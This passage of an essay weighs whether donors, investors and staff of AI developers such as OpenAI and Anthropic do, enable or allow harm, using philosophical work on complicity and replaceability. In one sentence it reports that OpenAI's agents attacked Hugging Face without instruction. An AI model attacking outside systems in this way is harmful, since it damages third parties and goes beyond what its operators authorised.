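Labour is harder to document than money, because companies rarely publish lists of who works on what and job titles can be misleading. For example, AI Business reported in 2021 that Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research and Daniela Amodei its vice president of safety and policy, and that at least nine of their colleagues had joined them at Anthropic. In his role, Dario oversaw research that made AI more powerful, even though he was among the people at OpenAI most worried about where it might lead.

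Anthropic's 2021 announcement included a list of its team's earlier research, and it mixes the two kinds of work. Some of it was about capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do:

- GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, could carry out many different tasks after seeing only a few examples.
- The work on scaling laws found that language models improve in a predictable way as developers add computing power, data and size. This gave companies a reason to expect that spending more would pay off.

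Other contributions were meant to make AI safer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out practical research questions, such as how to stop a system from causing damage as a side effect of its task. *Learning from Human Preferences* presented a way to train a system by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. The group had also studied what individual parts of a neural network do, hoping that people could eventually check a model's reasoning by looking inside it.

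Largely the same people had done both kinds of work, so we cannot tell what someone worked on just from knowing that they were safety-motivated. The same is true at Anthropic today. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks hold safety roles there, but an engineer who also joined out of concern for safety may work on making Claude better at writing software.

Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. By the end of September 2026 it had grown to about 5,300 people, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). Many of them presumably joined for the pay or because they found the work interesting, so the total is weak evidence of how many safety-motivated people the company employs. Former employees told Nolan that the company had sometimes struggled to preserve its original concern with safety as it grew.

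Some of the AI developers' staff came from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that had once tried to influence OpenAI. Karnofsky, who had funded OpenAI and sat on its board, helped to run Open Philanthropy until July 2023. He left in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. Open Philanthropy said that he would study which AI abilities might make a global catastrophe more likely, how to detect them early and what protections they would require. In early 2025, within eight years of funding OpenAI, he joined its rival Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith also moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic that November.

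People have also left AI developers. On the day Anthropic listed its shares, Jacob Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful ones without human direction. After researching safety at OpenAI, Steven Adler co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies.

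### The stock market listing and the founders' pledges

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, beating the record SpaceX had set that summer. The banks running the sale then bought millions more shares, which raised the total to about $93.5 billion. Reports of its value at the end of the first day range from $1.27 trillion to $1.76 trillion, probably because they count different shares. By the next afternoon, Anthropic was worth around $1.1 trillion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's figures.

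The listing made many people who had contributed labour very rich. Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. That price averaged $2.91, so at the listing a typical option let its holder buy a share for roughly $80 less than it was worth. Employees also held other equity equivalent to more than 1.1 billion shares. Cameron cites an outside estimate that nearly every employee became a millionaire, at least on paper, and that about 600 early staff now have more than $100 million each. Many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Until then they remain part-owners of a company whose dangers some of them are paid to assess. Carlsmith acknowledged the same conflict of interest when he took his job.

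Anthropic's seven founders each hold about 240 million shares, according to the company filing cited in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each stake was worth around $20 billion shortly after the listing. Each founder also sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, and together the founders control 50.1% of the shareholder vote.

All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) puts the total at $112 billion at the offering price. Each would still have about $4 billion after fulfilling the pledge. Anthropic's filing says the pledges are not legally binding, whereas Moskovitz and Tuna had already handed over their shares. Anthropic also plans to dedicate 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund.

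Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, recalls that when he and Dario Amodei were doctoral students, they spent a car journey discussing which causes could do the most good. It is not yet clear which causes will receive the new money from Anthropic's staff. Charities working on global health and animal welfare hope for a share, and the philosopher Peter Singer called the money a rare opportunity to reduce extreme poverty. A donor could therefore give away a fortune made from AI without spending any of it on making AI less dangerous.

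The main contributions are listed below, with the purposes that the contributors themselves have given where these are known.

| Contributor | Form of contribution | Date | Stated purpose | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Investment in DeepMind | Before Google bought it in 2014 | To displace investors who did not care about the danger | Early investor and director |
| Open Philanthropy | $30 million grant to OpenAI | 2017, over three years | To help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance | Funder, with a board seat for Karnofsky |
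| Holden Karnofsky | Oversight of OpenAI, then labour at Anthropic | 2017 to 2021; from 2025 | At OpenAI, to encourage alignment research, policy analysis and good basic research | Director, then employee |
| Jaan Tallinn | Investment in Anthropic, as leader of a $124 million round | May 2021 | Same as for DeepMind | Lead investor |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Investment in Anthropic, amount undisclosed | May 2021; moved to a nonprofit in early 2025 | "To promote safety, not racing" | Investors; Moskovitz was also a board observer |
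| FTX, under Sam Bankman-Fried | About $500 million for shares in Anthropic | 2022; sold in 2024 | Unclear | Investor without votes |
| Anthropic's seven founders | Labour at OpenAI, then at Anthropic | Anthropic from 2021 | To build large AI systems that are steerable, interpretable and robust | Founders and owners, who have pledged 80% of their equity |
| Joe Carlsmith | Labour at Anthropic | From November 2025 | To help in what he thought might be the best way open to him | Employee working on Claude's character |

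## Is funding or staffing a developer doing harm, enabling it or allowing it?

Open Philanthropy gave money to OpenAI, and Jaan Tallinn invested in Anthropic. If their money endangered anyone, it did so through what those companies chose to do with it. Philosophers disagree about how serious that kind of contribution is. A person does harm if she causes it herself, and she allows harm if she fails to prevent it. She enables harm if she supplies the means or removes the barrier that lets it happen.

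The distinction matters because duties not to harm are stricter than duties to aid. If enabling harm is morally like doing it, someone who funded a dangerous developer needs a very good reason. If it is like allowing harm, her duty was no stricter than that of a rich person who read about AI risk in 2017 and did nothing. Critics could not then say that she breached a duty not to harm, and the charge of complicity would be much weaker.

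### Two ways of enabling harm

Philosophers often discuss these distinctions using a runaway cart. If John pushes a cart down a hill and it injures Tom, John does harm. If the cart is already rolling and John could put a rock in its way but doesn't, he allows harm. Philosophers disagree about how to classify a third case, in which a rock already lies in the cart's path and John takes it away.

Barry and Øverland call this enabling. As Woollard (2019) explains in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, they think a clear case of doing harm has two features: the person is relevant to the harm because of something she did, and an unbroken causal process links her action to the injury. Pushing the cart has both features, leaving it rolling has neither, and taking away the rock has only the first, because John acts but no process runs from his hands through the cart to Tom.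 If the rock was instead holding a stationary cart at the top of the hill, Barry and Øverland say that removing it does harm, because doing so releases the energy that carries the cart into the victim.

People can also enable harm by giving someone else the means to do it, rather than by removing a barrier to harm already under way. Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, gives the example of a rich country that sells arms to a dictatorship, which uses them to terrorise its population. Barry considers knowingly supplying the means of harm a particularly bad way of contributing to it.

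The philosopher Samuel Rickless argues that enabling harm is morally equivalent to allowing it, but he defines enabling narrowly, as withdrawing an obstacle that would have stopped a process already under way from leading to foreseen harm. Grants, investments and labour usually supply means instead, so his conclusion doesn't automatically apply to a donor to OpenAI. The donor could describe OpenAI's lack of money as an obstacle she removed, but an arms dealer could say the same of a dictator's lack of guns, and few people would judge the dealer as leniently as a bystander.

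Some people do remove obstacles to dangerous AI. A lobbyist might help defeat a safety law, or a safety team might approve a model its company would otherwise have held back. Rickless's argument applies to them more directly.

### Is removing an obstacle like causing the harm?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philippa Foot distinguished four ways a person can be related to a harmful sequence of events: starting it, keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped, removing a barrier to it, and failing to stop it. Foot counted the first two as doing harm and the last two as allowing it.

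Two examples support her view of barriers. In one, a doctor unplugs a patient from a respirator to save five others who have just arrived. The doctor seems to let the first patient die rather than kill him. In the other, from Jeff McMahan, a man has given his accountant full control of his money. When he learns that the accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to give 10% of his income to save lives in a poor village, he calls to stop the payment. People die who would otherwise have lived, but the man seems only to have declined to help them.

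Other examples are harder for Foot and Rickless. A firefighter puts a net under someone who has jumped from a burning building, and the jumper's enemy pulls it away. Most people would say that the enemy killed him. Rickless replies that the enemy's malice distorts our judgement, and that a passer-by who moved the net to save five other people would merely be allowing the jumper to die. Kadri Vihvelin and Terrance Tomkow describe a man standing on a gallows with a noose around his neck while someone opens the trapdoor. Rickless agrees that this is doing harm, but says it differs from the other cases because nothing threatened the man until the trapdoor opened. Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out that in many guns, the trigger fires the bullet essentially by removing a barrier. Rickless could presumably give the same reply about guns as about the gallows.

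Vihvelin and Tomkow classify behaviour by whether the person acted, so they would say John harms Tom by taking away the rock. Jonathan Bennett and Warren Quinn reach the same verdict. Their approach easily accounts for the firefighter's net but has trouble with the man who telephones his accountant, since he also acted.

McMahan's account avoids both difficulties. On it, someone who withdraws protection merely allows harm if she provided the protection herself and it either needs more from her or has not yet started working. Otherwise she does harm. The man with the accountant merely allowed harm, because he stopped his own gift before it reached anyone, whereas the enemy did harm by removing a net that someone else had already put in place. By this test, a safety researcher who resigns merely allows any harm that her future work would have prevented, but a manager who switches off another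 team's working safeguards does harm.

Matthew Hanser puts these cases in a third category, preventing people from being saved. He thinks this is no worse than allowing harm, other things being equal, but worse if the resources the victim needs do not belong to the person who withholds them. Lippert-Rasmussen (2015), in *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?*, disagrees about the general equivalence and argues that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it, partly because people may act on a reasonable belief that an obstacle will stay where it is. Suppose a government left AI unregulated because it trusted developers' promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. A developer that then broke its promise would have removed a barrier others relied on.

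Barry and Øverland also think that enabling harm is worse than allowing it but less serious than doing it, because people who enable harm usually "give rise to cost", meaning that someone suffers a loss because of their presence or actions. If John had stayed at home, the rock would have stopped the cart and Tom would be fine, whereas Tom would still have been hurt if a bystander had stayed at home. This explanation works less well when somebody else would have moved the rock anyway, and many contributors to AI developers say that somebody else would have provided their help.

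A contributor's defence may also depend on who benefits. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, suggest that enabling harm is easier to justify than doing harm when it shifts a burden from some people to others, but harder to justify than allowing harm when it shifts a burden from ourselves to others. If they are right, a donor who accepted some danger to spare other people a greater one has a better defence than an employee who wanted the salary.

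Woollard agrees that we should distinguish enabling from both doing and ordinary allowing, but she thinks Barry and Øverland have not explained their two conditions well enough. Failing to prevent harm can involve action. If she is late to collect her children, the explanation may be that she was playing with a puppy. So we need to know which fact about someone's behaviour is relevant. She also doubts that energy and momentum can explain every causal process, because an internet bank transfer or a new law can also be part of an unbroken sequence.

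Woollard's other objection is about ownership. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped, and a parked car will stop it, but Bob drives the car away. Woollard thinks Bob does harm if the car is Victor's, but only allows harm if the car is his own. If a snake had bitten Bob and he needed to reach a hospital, he could permissibly take his own car but not Victor's. Barry replies that Bob enables harm in both cases, and that taking Victor's car is worse because it violates Victor's property rights and Bob would give up less by leaving it alone than by leaving his own. Acts in the same category can differ greatly in seriousness. For example, letting someone drown is much worse when rescue would be easy than when you would lose both legs.

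The disagreement would matter in the lobbyist's case. A safety law is arguably a protection that belongs to the public, so helping to repeal one would be more like driving away Victor's car than Bob's. A company's voluntary precaution is more like Bob's car, unless other people had good reason to depend on it.

### What ordinary people think

Barry and colleagues tested whether people who are not philosophers recognise enabling as a separate category. They ran three studies, each with 240 Americans recruited through the online work platform MTurk. Each participant read one of eight short stories about a cart rolling towards a man named Tom, so 30 people judged each story in each study. In the stories, another man, John, pushed the cart, left it rolling, removed a rock that would have stopped it, or put down a rock that prevented Tom from getting out of the way. In half of them, John knew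 that Tom would be hurt and could have avoided this without much sacrifice. In the others, nobody could have expected him to know.

Participants in the first study had to call John's conduct either doing harm or allowing harm. The second study added enabling harm as an option. In the third, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

| What John did | Did he know? | Chose "allowing" from two options | Chose "enabling" from three options | Average support for compensation |
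|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed the cart | Yes | 17% | 13% | 6.17 |
| Pushed the cart | No | 43% | 53% | 4.87 |
| Left the cart rolling | Yes | 90% | 20% | 4.27 |
| Left the cart rolling | No | 93% | 17% | 2.63 |
| Blocked Tom's escape | Yes | 40% | 53% | 6.00 |
| Blocked Tom's escape | No | 60% | 77% | 2.60 |
| Removed the rock | Yes | 37% | 37% | 5.87 |
| Removed the rock | No | 80% | 63% | 2.50 |

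Participants disagreed about the stories in which John moved a rock when they had only two options. When they could choose between doing, enabling and allowing, they most often chose enabling for these stories. The margin was narrow when John knowingly removed the rock, with 11 people choosing enabling, 10 doing and 9 allowing.

The results on compensation matter more for the charge against contributors. When John knew the danger, participants thought he owed about as much for moving a rock as for pushing the cart, and significantly more than for failing to stop it. But when he could not have known, they thought he owed no more for moving a rock than for failing to stop the cart. His knowledge raised average support for compensation by 1.3 points when he pushed the cart and by almost 3.4 points when he removed the rock.

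If people judged AI funders in the same way, how much a funder owed would depend heavily on premise 3 of the charge, that contributors knew or should have known about the danger. A donor who could not have known would owe little more than a bystander, but one who knew might owe nearly as much as the developer.

We should be careful about applying these results to AI. In every story, John was the only person who acted, whereas a developer must decide what to do with a donor's money. Tom was also certain to be hurt, but an AI catastrophe may never happen. The knowing John differed from the innocent one in more than knowledge, because participants read that he could have avoided the harm without giving up much. Only 30 people judged each story, so the studies could easily have missed modest differences between doing and enabling.

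People's choice of label also seems to depend partly on blame. More than half of participants said that John enabled harm when he pushed the cart without knowing that Tom was there, although philosophers regard pushing as a standard case of doing harm. They may have wanted a gentler word for someone who was not at fault. Even a larger and cleaner study would show only what most people think, and they could be mistaken.

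### Five ways of helping a developer

The distinction also applies to contributors who have so far helped to impose only a risk, not a harm. Someone can help put a cart at the top of a hill, or help fit its brakes, before anyone knows whether it will roll.

An unrestricted grant, such as Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, is best seen as enabling harm, because it supplied the means but OpenAI still had to choose whether to spend the money on making its systems more powerful. The grant was less serious than the arms sale to a dictator in Barry's example. A dictator's guns are mainly useful for violence, while OpenAI could also spend the money on safety and said that it wanted to build safe AI. A grant that rescued a dangerous developer from bankruptcy would be worse. Foot might say that the donor was keeping a harmful sequence going, which she counted as doing harm. OpenAI did not depend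 on the grant in this way in 2017, since it had other large donors.

Whether a donor who pays only for safety work is supplying the means to prevent harm depends on what the developer does with its own money. Suppose a developer has budgeted $5 million for safety research and a donor gives it another $5 million for the same purpose. If the developer keeps to its budget, spending on safety doubles. If it moves its own $5 million to training larger models, the donor has in effect given it an unrestricted grant. The donor could guard against this by requiring the developer to maintain its own safety spending, or by paying for work that the developer would never have funded.

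The people who invested in Anthropic in 2021 also supplied money, but they helped establish a new developer rather than adding to an existing one's budget. If Anthropic's work proves harmful, their contribution looks closer to starting a harmful sequence of events. Still, the founders started the company, and the investors' money gave them the chance to carry out their plan.

An investor who takes part in a company's decisions comes closer to doing harm. Barry imagines ten people voting on whether to hire a hitman to break a rival's legs. Eight vote in favour, and Barry holds all eight responsible for the injuries, along with the hitman. A director who votes to release a dangerous model is in a similar position, even if he joined the board to make the company safer. FTX's Anthropic shares carried no vote, so it had no such part in the company's decisions, though its money was as useful to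 the company as a voting investor's.

A job improving a model's capabilities comes closest to doing harm, because the engineer builds the dangerous system herself, while a funder gives money to someone else who may build it. If training such a model wrongly endangers people, she and her colleagues commit that wrong together, which would make them principals on Lepora and Goodin's account. Her position is less clear if the model is safe in the laboratory and becomes dangerous only when executives decide to release it, since she may then be more like someone who makes a weapon and lets others decide whether to fire it. A junior engineer who improves one small component is also harder to classify than the person who designed the whole system.

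The model may also cause harm without being instructed to. None of OpenAI's engineers told its agents to attack Hugging Face. If AI agents are simply machines, the engineers who built them are in much the same position as someone who builds a car with faulty brakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woollard has argued that how we apply the distinction between doing and allowing harm to people who design and use machines depends partly on norms and conventions that do not yet exist.

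Someone who works on alignment is mostly trying to prevent harm. If she fails despite her best efforts, she has not done harm, or even allowed it in the sense that deserves criticism. But she can enable harm in other parts of her job. Her company may be unable to sell a model because it is unreliable, and by making it reliable she may remove the obstacle to releasing it. Or her manager may ask her to sign a report that clears the model for release. If she signs it knowing that it is wrong, she is removing a barrier that she knows is preventing harm.

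### Does the developer's free choice clear the contributor?

The funder's most natural defence is that somebody else decided to build the dangerous system. Criminal lawyers in Britain and America have a similar idea, the autonomy doctrine, under which a person's free and intentional act breaks the moral connection between someone else's earlier conduct and the harm.

Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, rejects the doctrine as a view about morality. He imagines that Stringer wants Mouzone dead and knows that Mouzone murdered someone Omar loved. Stringer tells Omar about the murder, judging that there is an 80% chance that Mouzone will die as a result. Omar could resist the desire for revenge, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone and does so. Blomberg argues that Stringer is as blameworthy as he would be if he had shot Mouzone himself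 with the same chance of success. He holds that Omar is also fully to blame, but that this does not reduce Stringer's blame.

Stringer intended the killing, but safety-motivated contributors intend no harm. Blomberg thinks that someone who brings about another person's wrongdoing through recklessness or negligence can also be responsible for it, though not fully to blame. A donor who ignored clear signs that a developer was careless could therefore share responsibility for a disaster it caused, but she would deserve less blame than someone who wanted it.

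The defence still appeals to many people. Summers helps to explain why in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, where he finds that psychology experiments support the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's view that common sense singles out free choices as causes. After an AI disaster, most of us would probably say that the developer caused it, and mention the donor later if at all. But we can pick out the main cause and still blame others. We would blame an arsonist for a fire, and also the shopkeeper who sold him petrol after hearing his plans.

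Philosophers who write about war disagree about a similar argument. Some think that civilians who make weapons for an unjust war are less responsible for the killing because soldiers and commanders make free choices in between. Kelly (2023) tries to defend this view in *The Dissipation of Liability*. One objection is that free choices reduce responsibility only when they make the result harder to foresee. Someone who makes shells for an army at war knows how the army will use them, even if several officers must first decide to fire.

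Foreseeability also better explains the differences between AI funders. Anthropic announced in 2021 that it planned to deploy powerful systems, so its first investors can hardly have been surprised when it later did. OpenAI's donors in 2017 had much less reason to expect that a nonprofit laboratory would take billions of dollars from Microsoft and start a commercial race. OpenAI's later choices therefore reduce its donors' responsibility more than Anthropic's later choices reduce its investors' responsibility, even though both developers were equally free to choose.

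### When there may be no right answer

Some of these contributions may not fit neatly into any category. *The Doing/Allowing Distinction* (Colombo, 2018) argues that the difference between doing and allowing harm matters morally, but that there is not always a fact about where to draw the line. On Colombo's account, where the line falls depends partly on what people expect to happen and what they think others ought to do. Someone who regards investment in AI as ordinary business may see an early investor as part of the background, while someone who thinks nobody should be building superintelligence may see the same investor as having intervened to make it happen. In controversial cases, Colombo suggests looking at the details that lead people to different verdicts, which for an investor would include what he knew, what he wanted and how much control he had.

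Carlsmith has a more basic doubt. In *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, he imagines that Maria can survive only if Wilfred dies. In one case she would have to run him over, and in the other she would have to leave him without help. Many philosophers think that she must give up her own life in the first case but not in the second. Yet Wilfred loses as much either way, and Carlsmith sees no reason for him to prefer one death to the other. Carlsmith finds it hard to understand why a difference that doesn't matter to Wilfred should require Maria to die.

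If Carlsmith is right, a funder cannot excuse herself by saying that she only enabled the danger, because the people who face it are in no less danger. But her critics also lose their main reason for holding her to a stricter standard than a bystander who could have reduced the danger just as easily. Carlsmith leaves open whether the distinction could still be useful as a social rule, for example to divide up responsibilities. A rule that donors must answer for what they fund would give them a good reason to examine a developer closely before funding it.

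## Can someone be complicit if the developer would have succeeded anyway?

Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, thinks OpenAI would have found the money it needed in 2017 without the grant. He is claiming replaceability, meaning that someone else would have made the same contribution. An engineer makes a similar claim when she says her company could have hired somebody just as good, and so do developers when they say a rival would build the same systems. If these claims are true, the counterfactual difference, the gap between what happened and what would have happened without the contribution, may be tiny. But some philosophers think a person can be complicit without making any difference.

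### Would OpenAI have found the money elsewhere?

Moskovitz defended the grant on the Effective Altruism Forum after rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Holden Karnofsky. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started up without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so held its 2019 fundraising and created its for-profit arm earlier, though its other donors might have given more instead. He hoped that Open Philanthropy had slowed AI down by taking part, and was very sceptical that it had sped AI up.

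OpenAI already existed when Open Philanthropy made the grant, so the 0% figure is easy to accept, but few critics claim that the grant created OpenAI. Another commenter explained that they usually think that without the grant, OpenAI would have had less money or accepted a worse deal from somebody else, which might have slowed it down. The commenter also wondered why OpenAI would have given up a board seat if it had cheaper options. Moskovitz replied that young organisations routinely offer seats to their main backers. He recalled that Sam Altman had been inviting Open Philanthropy to join in and would not have minded if it had declined.

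Moskovitz and Karnofsky know more about these negotiations than almost anyone, but neither is neutral, because Moskovitz paid for the grant and Karnofsky took the board seat.

A different critic argued that the grant could have mattered even if OpenAI was sure to raise some money from others. Research that tries to advance the state of the art is unpredictable, and OpenAI needed results impressive enough to persuade Microsoft to invest $1 billion in 2019. If an expensive experiment disappoints, whether the researchers adjust it and try again may depend on how long their money will last.

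The critic compared this kind of research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a winning ball, which stands for an extremely impressive model. The chance of at least one win in *n* draws is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If OpenAI had $30 million from other sources, it would have about a 26% chance of a win, and a $30 million grant would raise this to 45%. If it already had $300 million, the same grant would raise its chance only from about 95% to 96%.

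The grant makes a difference only if all the draws paid for by other money fail and at least one of the grant's 30 extra draws succeeds. With *n* million dollars from elsewhere, the chance of this is 0.99ⁿ × 0.26. Moskovitz mentioned that OpenAI's original funders had in theory promised up to $1 billion. If OpenAI could have drawn on all of that, the grant would have added only about 0.001 percentage points to the chance of success. The critic accepted that the effect would be small if OpenAI had access to far more than $30 million. Moskovitz and the critic therefore disagreed partly about how much of the promised money OpenAI could have obtained, which a promise of "up to" $1 billion leaves unclear.

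Moskovitz thought the urn was a bad analogy in any case. OpenAI only needed to raise another $30 million when its money was running out, at whatever valuation investors would accept, and could do that without a model worth $1 billion to Microsoft. He had been on the board of Vicarious, which was purely a research laboratory for most of its life, and had seen it raise money several times because investors liked its story and its smaller achievements. If OpenAI could have done the same, losing the grant would have weakened its bargaining position somewhat but left it with nearly as many draws from the urn.

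The urn model also leaves out time. It counts a win in 2020 the same as a win in 2023, although critics of the grant complain mainly that it brought powerful AI sooner. Including time might not support the critics' case, though. If Moskovitz is right, OpenAI would have turned to commercial investors earlier without the grant, and they might have pushed it to grow faster than a charity did.

### Did staff matter more than money?

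In another forum discussion, in 2023, a commenter argued that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI mattered much less than the work of effective altruists and like-minded people at OpenAI. The commenter guessed that these people had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. The commenter still thought the grant was quite likely Open Philanthropy's best, and that most of these people would have worked at OpenAI without it.

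Very little supports the estimate. The commenter showed no calculation, gave a range whose top is six times its bottom, and acknowledged believing in a larger effect than other people they had talked to. Anyone making such an estimate has to guess who would have done these jobs instead, and how soon other companies would have had the same ideas. But the estimate isn't absurd, since some of the people at OpenAI most worried about AI worked on GPT-3 and scaling laws.

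Even if the estimate is right, it measures the combined effect of all these people's work. A company that can easily replace one good researcher cannot replace fifty at once. Each of them might truthfully say that her own resignation would have changed nothing, even though together they brought powerful AI forward by a year.

### "Someone else will do it"

In "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (1975; Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, Glover 2003), the philosopher Jonathan Glover discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Most of us are reluctant to take this excuse seriously, since a hired killer could say the same, but it is hard to answer if we judge acts by their consequences.

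Glover separates this excuse from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. A week later they feel guilty, so they try another method. Each villager has a bowl of 100 beans, and each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit goes home believing he has harmed no one, although the villagers are as hungry as they were after the first raid.

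Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, we should divide it among the people who cause it. If 100 similar acts together make a noticeable difference, each act does one hundredth of the harm. An engineer who brings a dangerous system forward by an hour therefore can't count her contribution as nothing. Elections are different because they have a sharp threshold, so a vote that doesn't decide the result has no effect on who wins. The speed of AI progress is more a matter of degree, but which company builds superintelligence first may be more like an election.

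The bandit example does not settle the chemical weapons case, because no one would have replaced a bandit who refused to take a bean. For the weapons case, Glover considers side effects. A scientist who turns down the job can look for more useful research, while the person who takes it instead might not have cared whether his work was useful. If the scientist accepts, he makes weapons research slightly more respectable among colleagues who trust his judgement. If he refuses on principle, he can also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Glover doubts that the scientist could safely take the job and work as slowly as possible, because someone who lies all day at work may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere.

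Glover calls side effects that reinforce themselves "spirals". For example, when people lose confidence in a currency, they stop buying it, which makes others lose confidence too. In the same way, a few respected researchers who refuse to work for AI developers could lead others to refuse too, even if the developers quickly fill every vacancy. But side effects do not always favour refusing. Glover accepts that an obscure scientist with a large family and hardly any chance of other work might be right to take the job.

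Asking "What if everyone did that?" helps less than it seems to. Glover reports the philosopher David Lyons's reply that we have to describe the act fully. We should ask what would happen if every qualified scientist accepted such a job *when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it*. Little would change, which is what the scientist said in the first place. Jaan Tallinn's concession to his critics avoids this problem because it concerned real investors who reason as he does, not an imaginary case.

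Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's essay, explains that Glover does not think an act is wrong if it truly makes no difference. But he recognises that if people generally believed this, they might use it to rationalise all sorts of terrible behaviour. Engineers and investors have a motive to overestimate how replaceable they are.

### Does complicity require making a difference?

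The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks that a replaceable person can still be responsible. In his 2000 book, he holds people accountable for wrongs in which they intentionally participate, "independently of the actual difference I make". *Interconnected Blameworthiness* (Collins and de Haan, 2021) quotes and criticises this principle. To participate in this sense, a person must mean to do her part in what she sees as a joint project, and the others' ideas of the project must overlap enough with hers. She is not accountable for things that nobody in the group could reasonably have expected.

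Kutz (2007) applies a similar idea to criminal law in *Causeless complicity*. He discusses Larkin, a New Zealander who overheard some men planning to burgle a liquor store and, without telling them, went to keep watch outside. The appeal court found that he arrived after the burglary was over, so it convicted him only of helping after the fact. But Kutz argues that if Larkin had arrived in time, he would have been an accomplice even if he never had to shout a warning and the burglary went exactly as it would have without him. Likewise, someone who hands a murderer a spare rifle is an accomplice even if the murderer's own gun works perfectly. Kutz requires only that the help could have made a difference, as do Lepora and Goodin.

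Kutz also had in mind the United States government lawyers who wrote memoranda defending the abusive interrogation of prisoners after the attacks of September 2001. He thinks much of the abuse would probably have happened even if the lawyers had refused, but he still considers them tainted by it.

Gardner, to whom Kutz was replying, thinks an accomplice must actually contribute to what the principal does, but he does not require the wrong to depend on that contribution. If a burglar uses tools that a friend lent him, the friend has helped with the burglary, even if the burglar could have got in without them. If the burglar leaves the tools in his van, the friend has only tried to help, and any influence the friend had must have come from encouragement. *The Contribution of Complicity* (Dyson, 2022) interprets English criminal law similarly, as requiring assistance to contribute significantly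 to the crime but not requiring that the crime would have failed without it.

Moskovitz's account of OpenAI's funding suggests a case on which Kutz and Gardner would disagree. Suppose one of the original funders promised money that OpenAI never had to use. Kutz could compare the promise to the spare rifle and hold the funder accountable for what OpenAI did, if she meant to take part in its project. Gardner would say the funder contributed only if the promise itself had some effect, perhaps by giving OpenAI the confidence to spend its other money faster.

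Gardner also answers the arms dealer who says that someone else would have sold the guns. The dealer may not change the total number of arms deals, but he makes deals of his own and prevents some by his competitors. He must justify the deals he makes. He may do so by pointing to the deals he prevented, but only if preventing them was his reason for trading in arms. Most arms dealers do it for the money, so they cannot use this defence.

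This distinguishes people who make the same claim about replaceability. Tallinn's wish to displace careless investors is the kind of reason Gardner would consider. An engineer who took a job for the salary and only later worked out that the next candidate would have been more reckless cannot use the same argument to justify taking the job. She could use it to justify staying, if it became her reason for staying. In either case, the argument would still need to be true and important enough to outweigh the danger.

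Collins and de Haan think that Kutz makes participants answerable for too much. One looter might run down a street shouting for others to join in, while another slips into a shop that someone else has broken open. Kutz would make both accountable for all the looting, although the first did much more to bring it about. They also imagine three siblings who set out to protect a fourth from a bully. Two only tell the bully off, but the eldest beats him up, which the other two neither expected nor knew the eldest was capable of. Collins and de Haan would hold members of a group responsible for more of what the others do if they share intentions, influence one another and know what the others are doing. By this test, a founder of an AI company is answerable for much more of its conduct than a new recruit who works on one small tool.

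### The chance of being one of those who cause the harm

In *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, Barry and Øverland look for a middle position. They describe a man called Robinson who lives on an island in a lake. Tom and 50 other people each shovel a load of garden waste into the lake. The rising water floods the island and Robinson drowns, but 40 loads would have been enough to kill him. Barry and Øverland call this overdetermined harm, because so many people contribute that no single person could have prevented it by refraining.

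They think the strength of Tom's reason not to shovel depends on how bad the result is and how likely he is to belong to the group whose waste floods the island. If the people shovel one after another, the first 40 kill Robinson and the other 11 don't. If Tom doesn't know his place in the order, his chance of being among the 40 is 40/51, or about 78%. If one load would be enough, his chance is 1/51.

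Tom's reason to refrain is still weaker than it would be if Robinson's life depended on him. Barry and Øverland would allow him to shovel if he needed to get rid of the waste to save another person from drowning, but they would not allow this if Robinson would otherwise have lived. Even when Robinson would die anyway, Tom may not shovel just to help a friend tidy her garden. If he is digging up precious stones, he should share the profit with Robinson or, if Robinson is dead, with Robinson's relatives.

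Barry and Øverland contrast their view with that of the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who argues that people have reason not to contribute to a harm because their contribution might trigger it. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect, but one in 25 leads to 25 deaths, so a shopper who doesn't know which purchase hers is should expect to cause about one death. Barry and Øverland object that this argument gives a person no reason to refrain if she knows her contribution won't trigger the harm, and only a weak reason if people contribute far more than is needed to cause it.

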